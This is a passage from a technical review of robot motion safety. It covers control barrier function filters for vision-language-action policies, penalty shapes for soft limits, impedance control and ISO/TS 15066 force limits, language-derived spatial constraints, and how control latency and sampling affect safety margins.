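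With limits on both angle and speed, every step complied. Simpler corrections, such as clipping each chunk after the policy produced it, also achieved 100% compliance. ActSafeGuard's advantage is in task performance. With $\pi_{0.5}$, its mean success rate over four tasks was 81.5%, compared with 76.8% for clipping and 75.3% with no limits. With a second policy, it roughly matched the 83% achieved without limits. The guarantee covers the commands in the chunk and, as with a CBF, the arm still has to track them.

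### Avoidance learned by the policy

A policy can also learn to avoid hazards from its training data alone, without explicit constraints. This adds no computation during execution and lets the policy plan its whole motion around the hazard, but it doesn't guarantee that any single command is safe. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two policies on demonstrations that stayed entirely within the limits on angle and speed. Without ActSafeGuard, only 48% of the steps of $\pi_{0.5}$ and 20% of those of the other policy met the limits. Many of the violations may have been tiny, since the limits were the exact extremes of the demonstrations, but the policies clearly had not learned where the limits were.

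Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents a model that controls arms and complete humanoids. According to the company, the model continuously balances the robot's centre of gravity so that a humanoid can safely step, squat and bend in cluttered spaces. This claim by the company about its own product concerns balance as much as hazards, and it includes no measured collision rate to compare with those in the table. It also isn't a guarantee, because it doesn't specify a set of states that the robot will provably stay in or the conditions under which it would.

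Google DeepMind's own safety framework does not rely on the policy alone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which discusses the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese and states that "no single slice is a perfect barrier". A CBF filter could serve as one of the physical safeguards. It needs only the policy's commands, the robot's state and a map of the hazards, so an engineer can add it to a policy that already avoids most hazards and use it to enforce a limit that was not in the training data.

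## Adjusting speed, force and angle with soft constraints

A safety filter suits limits with a clear boundary, such as the edge of the column over the laptop. Many preferences about how a robot should move have none. A cup tilted by 8° is closer to spilling than one tilted by 4°, and an arm passing a person at 0.6 m/s is more alarming than one at 0.5 m/s, but neither difference is a reason to abandon the task. Engineers usually express these preferences as soft constraints, which adjust the speed, force or angle of a motion and let the task continue.

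### What a penalty does to a speed limit

Suppose the task calls for 1 m/s near a person and the soft limit is 0.5 m/s. A simple way to combine the two is to choose the speed $v$ that minimises

$$(v-1)^2 + w(v-0.5)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = (1 + 0.5w)/(1+w)$, so a weight of 10 gives 0.545 m/s. The speed exceeds the limit by $0.5/(1+w)$ at every finite weight, because the slope of the penalty shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches 0.5 while the slope of the task cost does not. Getting within 1 cm/s of the limit requires a weight of 49.

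A linear penalty behaves differently. The cost is now

$$(v-1)^2 + w\max(0,\, v-0.5),$$

and above the limit it is lowest at $v = 1 - w/2$. The speed is 0.75 m/s at $w = 0.5$ and reaches 0.5 m/s exactly at $w = 1$. Larger weights change nothing, because slowing down further would raise the task cost without reducing the penalty.

The critical weight depends on the task. At the limit, going faster lowers the task cost at a rate of 1 per m/s, which equals the KKT multiplier $\lambda$ for the limit as a hard constraint. The linear penalty gives the same result as the hard constraint when $w$ is at least $\lambda$. If the task instead calls for 2 m/s, the rate at the limit is 3, and a weight of 1 lets the robot move at 1.5 m/s.

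| Weight | Squared penalty, task at 1 m/s | Linear penalty, task at 1 m/s | Squared penalty, task at 2 m/s | Linear penalty, task at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.75 m/s |
| 1 | 0.75 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.25 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 10 | 0.545 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.636 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 100 | 0.505 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.515 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

An engineer who wants the robot to stay within a limit whenever it can should therefore use a linear penalty, with a weight well above the largest multiplier that any expected task produces. A squared penalty is better for a gradual trade-off between the task and the limit, but the robot will then exceed the limit slightly most of the time. One remedy is to set the target below the limit. With a weight of 10 and a target of 0.45 m/s, the first task runs at exactly 0.5 m/s. Weights also depend on units. Measuring tilt in degrees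 instead of radians multiplies a squared penalty by about 3,300, so a weight copied from one robot to another may have a very different effect.

A quadratic program can't contain the $\max$ in the linear penalty, so software replaces it with a slack variable $s$:

$$\min_{v,\,s}\ (v-1)^2 + ws \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le 0.5 + s, \quad s \ge 0 .$$

With $h = 0.5 - v$, the first constraint is $h \ge -s$. The slack is most useful when limits conflict. If the arm must move at 0.7 m/s or faster to get clear of a closing door, a hard limit of 0.5 m/s leaves the solver with no feasible solution. With slack, the solver returns 0.7 m/s and $s = 0.2$, and software can record $s$ as the size of the violation.

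The shape of the penalty also matters when two soft limits conflict. Suppose one limit is a maximum of 0.5 m/s, the other is a minimum of 0.8 m/s, and there is no task objective. Squared penalties with equal weights give 0.65 m/s, which breaks both limits by the same amount. Linear penalties with unequal weights fully satisfy the limit with the larger weight and break the other by 0.3 m/s.

### Slowing down

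Speed is the easiest of the three parameters to adjust, because the robot can slow down without changing its path. A planner can store a path as joint angles $q(s)$, where $s$ now measures progress from start to goal, and let the controller set how fast $s$ advances. At half the planned rate, every joint moves at half its planned speed, and the accelerations and kinetic energy drop to a quarter. The water in the cup sloshes less, and the arm passes only through configurations the planner has already checked. However, those checks cover only stationary objects, and at half speed the arm spends twice as long where a person may reach.

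The same factor has to apply to all joints. If two joints should move at 1.0 and 0.4 rad/s and the limit is 0.5 rad/s, scaling gives 0.5 and 0.2, which keeps the arm on its path. Clipping each joint separately gives 0.5 and 0.4, which takes the arm off its path and could cause a collision.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning*, adjusted the speed of a robot that has no stored path. Their learned policy outputs palm and fingertip velocities, and a quadratic program (QP) finds the joint velocities that best match them within the limits. Reducing the arm's joint speed limit from 2 to 1 rad/s made grasps take longer, but success rates held up without retraining. The policy tolerates the change because it receives the actual positions of the hand and the object 100 times a second and corrects its commands. The QP's limits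 are hard constraints, but an operator can change their values while the robot is running.

A uniform slowdown wastes time when the cup is far from the laptop, whereas a lower CBF gain slows only the approach. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced the product $\alpha h$ in the CBF condition with a function $\alpha(h)$, equal to $h^2$ for normal motion and $h^2/4$ for cautious motion. For the simplified column with a half-width of 20 cm, a cup 30 cm to one side of the centre may approach at up to 10.4 cm/s normally and 2.6 cm/s with caution. After one second at the speed limit, which falls as the cup gets closer, the cup is 24.9 cm from the centre in normal motion and 27.9 cm in cautious motion.

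This kind of caution is still a hard constraint, and it lets the arm sweep along the edge of the column at full speed. Slowing the arm's motion in every direction near a person requires a separate penalty or cap on total speed.

### Setting force through stiffness

Impedance control makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target position. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CompVLA*, write this behaviour as

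$$\Lambda \ddot{\tilde x} + D \dot{\tilde x} + K \tilde x = F_{\text{ext}},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the gap between the actual and target positions, $F_{\text{ext}}$ is the external force, and $\Lambda$, $D$ and $K$ set the apparent mass, damping and stiffness. When the hand is at rest, the equation reduces to $F_{\text{ext}} = K\tilde x$. If a shelf is 2 cm closer than the robot's map indicates, the arm presses on it with 20 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, but only 5 N at 250 N/m.

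Low stiffness makes the arm less accurate. If the controller underestimates the mass of a full cup by 0.5 kg, the hand sags by 5 mm at 1,000 N/m and by 2 cm at 250 N/m. A low-stiffness arm also can't hold a wiping or cutting path precisely.

Stiffness alone doesn't cap the force either. If a person's hand blocks the arm while the target keeps moving, the target can get 10 cm ahead, and even the softer spring then pushes with 25 N. To cap the spring force at 5 N, the controller has to keep the target no more than 2 cm ahead of the hand. This limits the force of sustained pressing but not the impact when the arm first makes contact.

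A filter could in principle enforce $h = F_{\max} - F$ directly, but contact makes this difficult. Before the arm touches anything, $F$ is zero and $h$ has its largest value, so $h$ does not indicate that contact is near. If the arm then hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m at 0.1 m/s, the force rises by 5 N in one millisecond. Zhang and colleagues observe that the equations of motion change abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, so one smooth barrier function often fails to cover them all. Impedance control avoids part of the problem because the spring limits the force without the software first having to detect contact.

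### Learning when to be soft

The right stiffness changes during a task and depends on direction. A robot erasing a whiteboard should be stiff along the board, to follow its wiping path, and soft towards the board. CompVLA learns how stiff to be in each direction from demonstrations in which a person guides the arm remotely while a sensor records force and torque. Its training software finds the direction of the contact force at each moment and assigns low stiffness to that direction and high stiffness to the two perpendicular directions.

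The model also predicts a virtual displacement, which moves the spring's target into the surface, because low stiffness alone would not press the eraser against the board. The displacement equals the demonstrated force divided by the low stiffness. For a demonstrated force of 10 N and a stiffness of 500 N/m, the target is 2 cm inside the board. During execution, the model predicts the stiffness and displacement from camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, without a force sensor. On three contact-rich tasks, CompVLA had a higher average success rate than VLAs that output only motion, including two that receive force or torque readings.

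The arm learns the force the demonstrator needed for the task, and this force has no built-in maximum. In the example above, the arm presses with 25 N instead of 10 N if the board is 3 cm closer than expected. The side of the hand could hit an unexpected object much harder if it is moving in a stiff direction. Higher task success therefore doesn't show that the arm is safe to touch.

Other systems let a vision-language model choose the stiffness. In *OmniVIC* (2025), the model looks at the scene about once a second and picks a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m. Software sets the damping to $2 \times 0.707\sqrt{K}$, which keeps oscillations small for an apparent mass of 1 kg but less so for a heavier one. In one task on a real arm, this controller reduced stiffness during contact and stayed within the force limit, while the baseline exceeded the limit and failed. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026)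 adds a correction from a force sensor. A vision-language model proposes stiffness and damping from the context, and the system then adjusts both using real-time force readings to keep the contact force below a threshold. This makes sense because images can show that the robot is about to touch a cable, but the sensor is needed to measure how hard it is pressing.

Changing stiffness while the robot moves can make it unstable. A spring stretched by 2 cm stores 0.05 J at 250 N/m and 0.2 J at 1,000 N/m. If software raises the stiffness while the spring is stretched, the motors supply the extra 0.15 J, enough to accelerate a 1 kg mass to 0.55 m/s. If the software lowers the stiffness each time the arm passes its target and raises it again at the end of the swing, every swing adds energy, and the oscillation grows unless damping removes energy faster.

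An energy tank prevents this by tracking a store of energy. Damping adds to the store, raising the stiffness draws from it, and the controller blocks the increase when too little energy is left. Stability proofs for a constant stiffness don't cover changes in stiffness. The proof behind CompVLA's controller assumes fixed gains and no external force, but CompVLA varies its stiffness during contact. It also uses a simplified version of the controller in the proof.

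### How much force a person can tolerate

A limit on how hard a robot may press on a hand has to come from measurements on people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace these limits to two sources, one of them a study in Mainz that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. A 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 adopted the limits unchanged.

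The volunteers experienced slow, sustained pressure. For brief contacts of under half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, because tissue tolerates short loads better. It then converts force into speed by treating the body part as a spring. If $m_R$ is the effective mass of the arm at the point of contact, $m_H$ the effective mass of the body part and $k$ the stiffness of the tissue, the energy that the collision stores in the tissue must not exceed what the tissue can hold at the force limit:

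$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} .$$

For example, take an invented case with a force limit of 150 N, a tissue stiffness of 75,000 N/m, and effective masses of 4 kg for the arm and 1 kg for the hand. The tissue can absorb 0.15 J before the force reaches the limit, so the arm may approach at up to 0.61 m/s relative to the hand. The formula does not include the controller's stiffness because the model ignores the motors during the collision. Lowering that stiffness reduces the pressing after an impact, but only a lower speed or a lower effective mass makes the impact itself gentler. The effective mass changes with the arm's posture and direction of motion, so a single speed limit has to assume the highest value.

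To apply the table, the software must identify which body part the arm might touch, because confusing a face with a shoulder would lead it to use the wrong row. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists detecting the body segments within the robot's reach as a separate requirement. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the limit in terms of the relative speed between the threatened body part and the nearest link of the arm, so the robot must also estimate that speed.

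The specification is also ambiguous about which limit applies. Suppose the arm pins a hand against the table for 0.2 seconds and then retracts. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that one definition makes this a sustained contact, because the hand cannot recoil, while another passage requires sustained contact to last longer. If the contact counts as brief, the permitted force is at least twice as high, and the permitted speed in the illustration above rises from 0.61 to 1.22 m/s. For a robot working over a table, the lower limit is safer, and it should be a hard ceiling regardless of the stiffness and speed a learned model selects.

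### Tilt, and the complete filter of Brunke and colleagues

A cost on angle usually has two parts, one for how far the cup tilts and one for how fast it rotates. Brunke and colleagues put both into the QP that also enforces their hard constraints. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 + w_1 \lVert e - \psi \rVert^2 + w_2 \lVert \psi \rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(q,u) \ge -\alpha_i\bigl(h_i(q)\bigr) \quad \text{for every hard constraint } i .$$

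Here $u_{\text{cmd}}$ contains the joint velocities that the operator or policy requested, and $\psi$ is the rotation that the hand would make in the next cycle. The vector $e$ is the rotation that would return the hand to the orientation it had when it picked up the object. The hard constraints cover the forbidden regions derived from the language model, collisions with objects, self-collisions of the arm, and limits on joint angle and speed. Caution lowers $\alpha_i$ for a particular object. When the robot holds a dry sponge, both rotation weights are zero.

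In a one-axis version of the rotation cost, suppose the operator keeps asking for 1° of rotation per cycle, and the departure from that command is also measured in degrees. The hand settles where the command and the rotation cost balance, at a tilt of $1°/w_1$, which is 1° when $w_1 = 1$ and 10° when $w_1 = 0.1$. If the operator asks for 2° per cycle, the tilt doubles. The weight $w_2$ slows the rotation but doesn't affect the final angle. As with the squared speed penalty, a large enough command can produce any tilt.

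Brunke and colleagues softened the tilt limit, originally a permitted range for the orientation error, into a cost to keep the QP solvable, because an arm that has to keep its elbow off the table and its hand out of the column may need to turn its wrist to move at all. The cost covers rotation about every axis, so it also penalises turning an upright cup about its vertical axis, even though this spills nothing.

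To generate the rules, the software first labels each object by comparing its image with a list of known categories. It then asks the language model several times about each of 12 spatial relationships, such as above, under and around, and takes the majority answer. Separate questions cover caution and rotation. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, 60% of the constraints this approach generated were correct (precision), and it found 99% of those it should have found (recall). Asking for all the rules in a single prompt gave 29% precision and 78% recall.

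For a set of 50 true constraints, those figures amount to one missed constraint and about 33 unnecessary ones. Adding unnecessary constraints is safer than missing true ones, but every unnecessary hard constraint takes away space that the robot may need. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the figures may be optimistic for new objects.

Operators then steered the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, with five trajectories per combination for each method. The full filter had no violations in its 40 trajectories.

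| Scene | Held object | Time in violation, no filter | Time in violation, geometry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% |
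| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% |

Averaged over all 40 trajectories, the violation rate was 46% without a filter, 30% with the geometric filter and 0% with the full filter. These rates cover only the four groups of hard constraints. They exclude tilt because the softened rotation cost sets no limit that a trajectory could violate.

The evidence on rotation is weaker. In the scene with books, the hand's median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup of water than with the dry sponge. Only the cup had the rotation cost, but people also tend to steer more carefully when they are holding water, and the other constraints differed between the two objects. Testing the cup with and without the cost would isolate its effect. A low median also doesn't rule out brief, fast rotations that could cause a spill.

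In a small user study on moving a bottle, operators completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent violating constraints fell from 5% to zero. The group also placed the filter behind learned diffusion policies in a kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

Brunke and colleagues named changing environments as future work, and later systems have extended language rules in other ways too. *From Words to Safety* accepts free-form instructions from a user, so the rules can follow personal preferences that change with the situation, and its filter samples motions instead of solving a QP. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the fitted shapes with a filter that receives camera images, the robot's own state and a sentence such as "avoid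 the milk box and the wine bottle", without exact object positions. It also handles rules about order, such as grasping the red cube before the blue one, but its tests are in simulation. These systems widen the range of rules a robot can accept, but choosing a weight for each soft rule remains a problem.

### Training with limits or enforcing them in a controller

Soft constraints can also shape a policy during training, after which the robot runs the policy with no constraint in the loop. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm this way, under lunar gravity. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, it loses a fraction $\delta$ of its current and all later reward:

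$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,-h_i)}{m_i}\right),$$

where $m_i$ is a running estimate of the largest violation of limit $i$ so far in training. The ceiling $p_i$ is 1 for hard constraints, such as not falling over, and reaches 0.25 for soft ones. A soft violation half as large as the largest so far therefore costs 12.5% of later reward per step. Ten such steps, which last 0.2 seconds, leave the policy with 26%.

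This scheme can favour violations when the reward contains penalties. Suppose a step earns 0.2 for the task and loses 0.5 for using too much power, for a total of −0.3. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ raises the total to −0.225, so breaking a limit improves the score. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low power instead of penalising high power, which keeps every term at zero or above.

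They compared the full policy with one trained without soft constraints, using 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds each on easy terrain. The hard constraints stayed on for both.

| Soft limit | Time in violation with soft constraints | Time in violation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque, 35 N m | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joint speed, 30 rad/s | 0% | 4.89% |
| Leg posture, 0.4 rad from normal | 6.45% | 38.60% |
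| Body speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Foot slip, 0.2 m/s | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The policy with soft constraints broke no hard constraint in any of the 5,000 episodes. Of the soft constraints, it broke the speed limit most often because the robot can't reach the farthest targets without speeding at some point. Those targets are 2.5 m away, exactly the distance a robot covers in ten seconds at the limit of 0.25 m/s. The soft constraint let the policy exceed the limit to complete the task. The percentages don't show by how much the robot exceeded each limit.

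Lee and colleagues argue for the opposite arrangement. In their system the policy has no reward term for joint limits, and a QP running 500 times a second enforces limits on joint angle, joint speed and collision distance. Its collision constraint is

$$\Gamma + \dot\Gamma H \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the distance to a collision, $H$ is a short time horizon and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. With $h = \Gamma - \varepsilon$, this is a CBF condition with a gain of $1/H$. They contend that safety penalties compete with the task reward during training and guarantee nothing when the robot meets a situation unlike its training data. Changing a limit in a policy trained that way usually means training it again, whereas an operator can change a number in the QP.

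In simulation, the two-part policy with the QP lifted objects in 81.4% of attempts with a five-fingered hand, compared with 13.2% for an end-to-end policy that had to learn the limits through its reward. The end-to-end policy also had to learn how joint motions move the hand, so moving the limits into a controller explains only part of the gap. The system transferred to a physical arm and hand, which picked up 22 of 26 new objects within a few attempts.

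The case for training is that a QP optimizes over only one cycle. It can reduce an excessive joint speed, but it can't choose a different gait to keep the feet from slipping, as a trained policy can. Lee and colleagues implicitly accept part of this argument, because they run the QP during training so that the policy learns to work through it. Their trained policy mostly commanded palm speeds below 0.3 m/s, which the QP could follow accurately without violations. To run quickly on the graphics card, the training version of the QP replaces each hard limit with a steep penalty. After training, they use a standard constrained solver.

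The two results don't contradict each other, because the lunar comparison tests soft constraints against no soft constraints and includes no controller that enforces the same limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues suggest adding a certified safety filter, and they note that work involving contact would need limits on the arm's forces, which their policy doesn't have. A knee-torque violation rate of 0.006% means three seconds of violations in nearly 14 hours of simulated motion. That is negligible for a motor that overheats slowly, but if the limit were on the force against a person's hand, someone could be injured in that time. The controller should therefore enforce that force limit even when training has made violations rare.

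## Meeting the timing limits of motor control

Every filter and planner works from measurements that are slightly out of date. The arm and the people around it keep moving while the software computes, so a correction can arrive too late and the robot can violate a limit that holds in theory.

### A latency budget for one command

To budget for latency, an engineer lists every stage between a change in the world and the robot's response, and finds the longest time each can take. The figures below show typical delays, but they come from different robots, so their sum isn't the latency of any one system. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter on a four-legged robot. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) ran a VLA on two-armed robots over a local network.

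| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 15 Hz lidar, Yamaguchi and colleagues | Up to 67 ms until the next scan |
| Perception | Complete filter with vision, Park and colleagues | 49.3 ms |
| Constraint evaluation | Poisson solve and QP, Wilkinson and colleagues | 8.5 ms |
| Optimisation | QP with five constraints, Agarwal and Raghunathan | At most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps |
| Policy inference | $\pi_{0.5}$, Black and colleagues | 76 ms, or 97 ms with their method |
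| Policy inference | $\pi_{0.5}$ on a laptop's integrated graphics, Agarwal and Raghunathan | 343 ms, or 177 ms after trimming |
| Communication | Local network, Black and colleagues | 10 to 20 ms |
| Actuation | Franka control interface | Up to 1 ms, plus the arm's mechanical response |

Agarwal and Raghunathan trimmed the policy's computation without retraining it. They removed an empty camera slot that the network was still processing, cut the space reserved for text from 200 tokens to 64, and halved the number of steps the policy takes to refine each action chunk.

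Suppose someone moves a hand into the arm's path, and the robot has the 15 Hz lidar, a 20 Hz control loop and a filter that takes 8.5 ms. If the hand moves just after a scan, the next scan comes 67 ms later, and the control loop may start up to 50 ms after that. Computing and sending the command take another 9.5 ms. The total delay is 126 ms at worst and 68 ms on average, not counting the arm's mechanical response. Most of the delay is spent waiting for the next scan and the next control cycle, so a faster solver would hardly help. Doubling the lidar and control loop rates would cut the worst case to 68 ms.

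A response that depends on the policy takes much longer. In Black and colleagues' setup, inference and network communication take 107 to 117 ms, or about six control steps of 20 ms. If a new inference starts only every 25 actions, a change that occurs just after one image is captured won't be seen until the next image half a second later, and the new motion starts about 0.62 seconds after the change. A safety filter therefore needs a path from the sensors to the motors that bypasses the policy.

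Published delays often cover only part of this path. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) measures from when the software has an image to when the new chunk is ready, which leaves out the camera's delay. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) measures from camera capture to when the command is sent. An engineer has to add the arm's response time to either figure.

### Why the slowest cycle matters

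Delays also vary from one cycle to the next. *World Action Models in Real Time* attributes this to fluctuating network delay, GPU scheduling and the number of queued commands. Early commands can't make up for a late one. If 99 commands take 20 ms and one takes 300 ms, the mean is only 23 ms, but an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 30 cm before the late command arrives.

At 20 steps a second, a controller exceeds its 99th-percentile computation time about once every five seconds. Agarwal and Raghunathan's QP has room for these slower steps because it takes only 2.2 ms of a 50 ms cycle. Park and colleagues' filter takes 49.3 ms of a 50 ms cycle, so it misses the deadline if it runs 1.5% slower.

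Black and colleagues' software plans each chunk for the longest of its most recent delays. This works well for smooth motion, but the next delay may be longer than any so far. To enforce a safety constraint, engineers need to set a fixed deadline, size the margins for it, and make the robot treat a late command as a fault.

### Turning delay into distance

Distance travelled is speed times delay. The last column adds a person who walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s.

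| Delay | Example | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm and person together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | One cycle at 1 kHz | 1 mm | 2.6 mm |
| 22 ms | One cycle at 45 Hz, as in Brunke and colleagues' filter | 2.2 cm | 5.8 cm |
| 126 ms | Worst case of the filter path above | 12.6 cm | 33 cm |
| 343 ms | One untrimmed policy call | 34 cm | 89 cm |
| 620 ms | Response through the policy | 62 cm | 1.6 m |

ISO/TS 15066 turns this reasoning into a protective separation distance. The robot has to start stopping while the person is still at least this far away, so that it comes to rest before they meet. For constant speeds,

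$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_h + Z_r .$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the stopping time and $B$ is the braking distance. $C$ allows for a body part that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the two $Z$ terms cover uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

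Take a person at 1.6 m/s, a robot at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.3 s and a braking distance of 0.15 m. Leaving out $C$ and the uncertainty terms, the distance is

$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 \text{ m}.$$

Another 0.2 s of delay raises the distance to 1.41 m, because both the person and the robot keep moving at full speed during the reaction time. To keep the distance at 0.89 m despite the slower perception, the robot would have to slow to about 0.48 m/s, assuming it brakes equally hard.

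These distances suit a person walking up to a robot. An arm that shares a table with a person can't stay nearly a metre from their hands, so it also needs the limits on force and contact speed.

### What happens between samples

The CBF guarantee assumes continuous control, but a real controller holds each command for a sampling period $T$. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) points out that meeting the CBF condition only at the sampling instants does not guarantee safety.

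One cause is a gain that is too high for the loop's update rate. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a flat boundary, the gain is 60 per second and the filter runs at 45 Hz. At 1.5 cm from the boundary, the condition permits the arm to approach at 0.9 m/s. At that speed, the arm covers 2 cm before the next update and ends up 5 mm past the boundary. In this simple case, the gain has to stay below $1/T$, or 45 per second, where $T$ is the update period.

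A robot can cross a curved boundary between controller updates at any gain. Suppose the hand has to stay within 50 cm of a point, so $h = 0.25 - \lVert p \rVert^2$ with $p$ in metres. At the edge, the condition permits the hand to move along the circle at 1 m/s, since $\dot h$ is zero at that instant. If the controller holds this velocity for 0.1 seconds, the hand moves in a straight line and ends 1 cm outside the boundary.

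The simplest margin comes from the fastest possible fall of $h$. If $h$ can fall by at most $D$ per second, it can fall by at most $DT$ between samples, so a robot with $h \ge DT$ at one sample cannot break the constraint before the next. For a distance that shrinks at up to 1 m/s, the margin is 2.2 cm at 45 Hz and 1 mm at 1 kHz. The filter also has to keep $h$ above the margin at every sample. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) does this with a condition on consecutive samples, which in a simplified form is

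$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k) + \delta, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1 .$$

If $h(x_k)$ is at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is also at least $\delta$, and so is $h(x_{k+1})$. Setting $\delta = DT$ therefore keeps $h$ at or above the margin from sample to sample.

This margin assumes that $h$ might start falling at full speed straight after a sample. But the filter has just chosen a command and knows $\dot h$ at that moment, so it only needs to allow for how much $\dot h$ can change. Let $\eta$ be the fastest rate at which $\dot h$ can fall. With the signs converted to the convention used here, Breeden and colleagues require

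$$\dot h(x_k) \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h(x_k) + \frac{1}{2}T\eta .$$

At a time $\tau$ after the sample, this gives

$$h \ge h(x_k) + \dot h(x_k)\,\tau - \frac{1}{2}\eta\tau^2 \ge \Bigl(1 - \frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\Bigr)h(x_k) + \frac{1}{2}\eta\tau(T-\tau),$$

which cannot be negative while $\tau$ is between zero and $T$. In the circle example, $\eta$ is 2 m²/s². A hand at the edge must then move inwards at 10 cm/s with a 10 Hz loop, which brings it back exactly to the edge after 0.1 seconds. With a 1 kHz loop, 1 mm/s is enough.

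Breeden and colleagues prove that their added term is at most half the size of one based on how steeply the parts of the CBF condition vary. In simulation, their conditions let a wheeled robot and a spacecraft complete tasks that an older, more conservative condition prevented.

Another option is to tolerate a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding commands is small enough, the robot stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. An engineer can shrink the safe set in advance so that the enlarged version is still acceptable.

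Agarwal and Raghunathan's VLA filter has no sampling margin, though they say adding one could strengthen its guarantee. The filter also updates the hazard's position only every fifth step, or 250 ms. In their tests the hazard moved at 5 cm/s, so it travelled 1.25 cm between updates, but a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 12.5 cm.

### Predicting the state forward

A sampling margin covers the time between commands but not the delay before a command takes effect. Suppose the arm is at rest 10 cm from a boundary, the gain is 10 per second (the value Agarwal and Raghunathan use), and each command takes effect after 0.1 seconds. The filter permits 1 m/s. By the time the first reduced command reaches the motors, the arm has already covered the 10 cm, and it overshoots by 5 cm before reversing. In this model, an arm that starts from rest and always moves at the full permitted speed stays within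 the boundary only if the gain times the delay is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gain can be at most about 3.7 per second.

Delay compensation allows higher gains. The software stores the commands it has sent that haven't taken effect yet, and uses the robot's model to compute where they will take the arm. It then evaluates $h$ at that predicted state:

$$\hat x(t+d) = x(t) + \int_t^{t+d} \bigl(F(x) + G(x)u\bigr)\,ds .$$

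If the prediction is exact, the filter works as if there were no delay, and the arm in the example slows down before it reaches the boundary.

The model usually predicts the arm's own motion well, so most of the error comes from predicting the surroundings. If a person's hand can accelerate at 5 m/s², a prediction that assumes constant velocity over a delay of $d$ seconds may be wrong by $\frac{1}{2} \times 5 \times d^2$ metres. This is 2.5 cm for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 22.5 cm for 0.3 seconds. Halving the delay cuts this error to a quarter. The delay is also an estimate. If the software assumes 100 ms and the command takes 130 ms, an arm moving at 1 m/s is 3 cm further along than predicted.

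Estimating speed adds measurement noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues extrapolate $h$ linearly from two of its recent values. If two distance measurements 67 ms apart are each wrong by up to 1 cm, the estimated speed may be wrong by 0.3 m/s. A prediction 0.2 seconds ahead may then be off by 7 cm.

The margin has to cover these errors too. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) starts from a state estimate with bounded error and bounds how far the state can move during one sampling period under bounded disturbances. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) uses a backup controller in its safety condition and assumes that the backup, too, can change its output only once per period. Both approaches depend on bounds that someone has to supply, and the bound on what a person might do is the hardest to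 justify.

### Keeping slow models out of the fast loop

A slow model takes the least computation when it runs only once, before the arm moves, as in the work of Brunke and colleagues and of Agarwal and Raghunathan. However, its output is then not updated when the scene changes.

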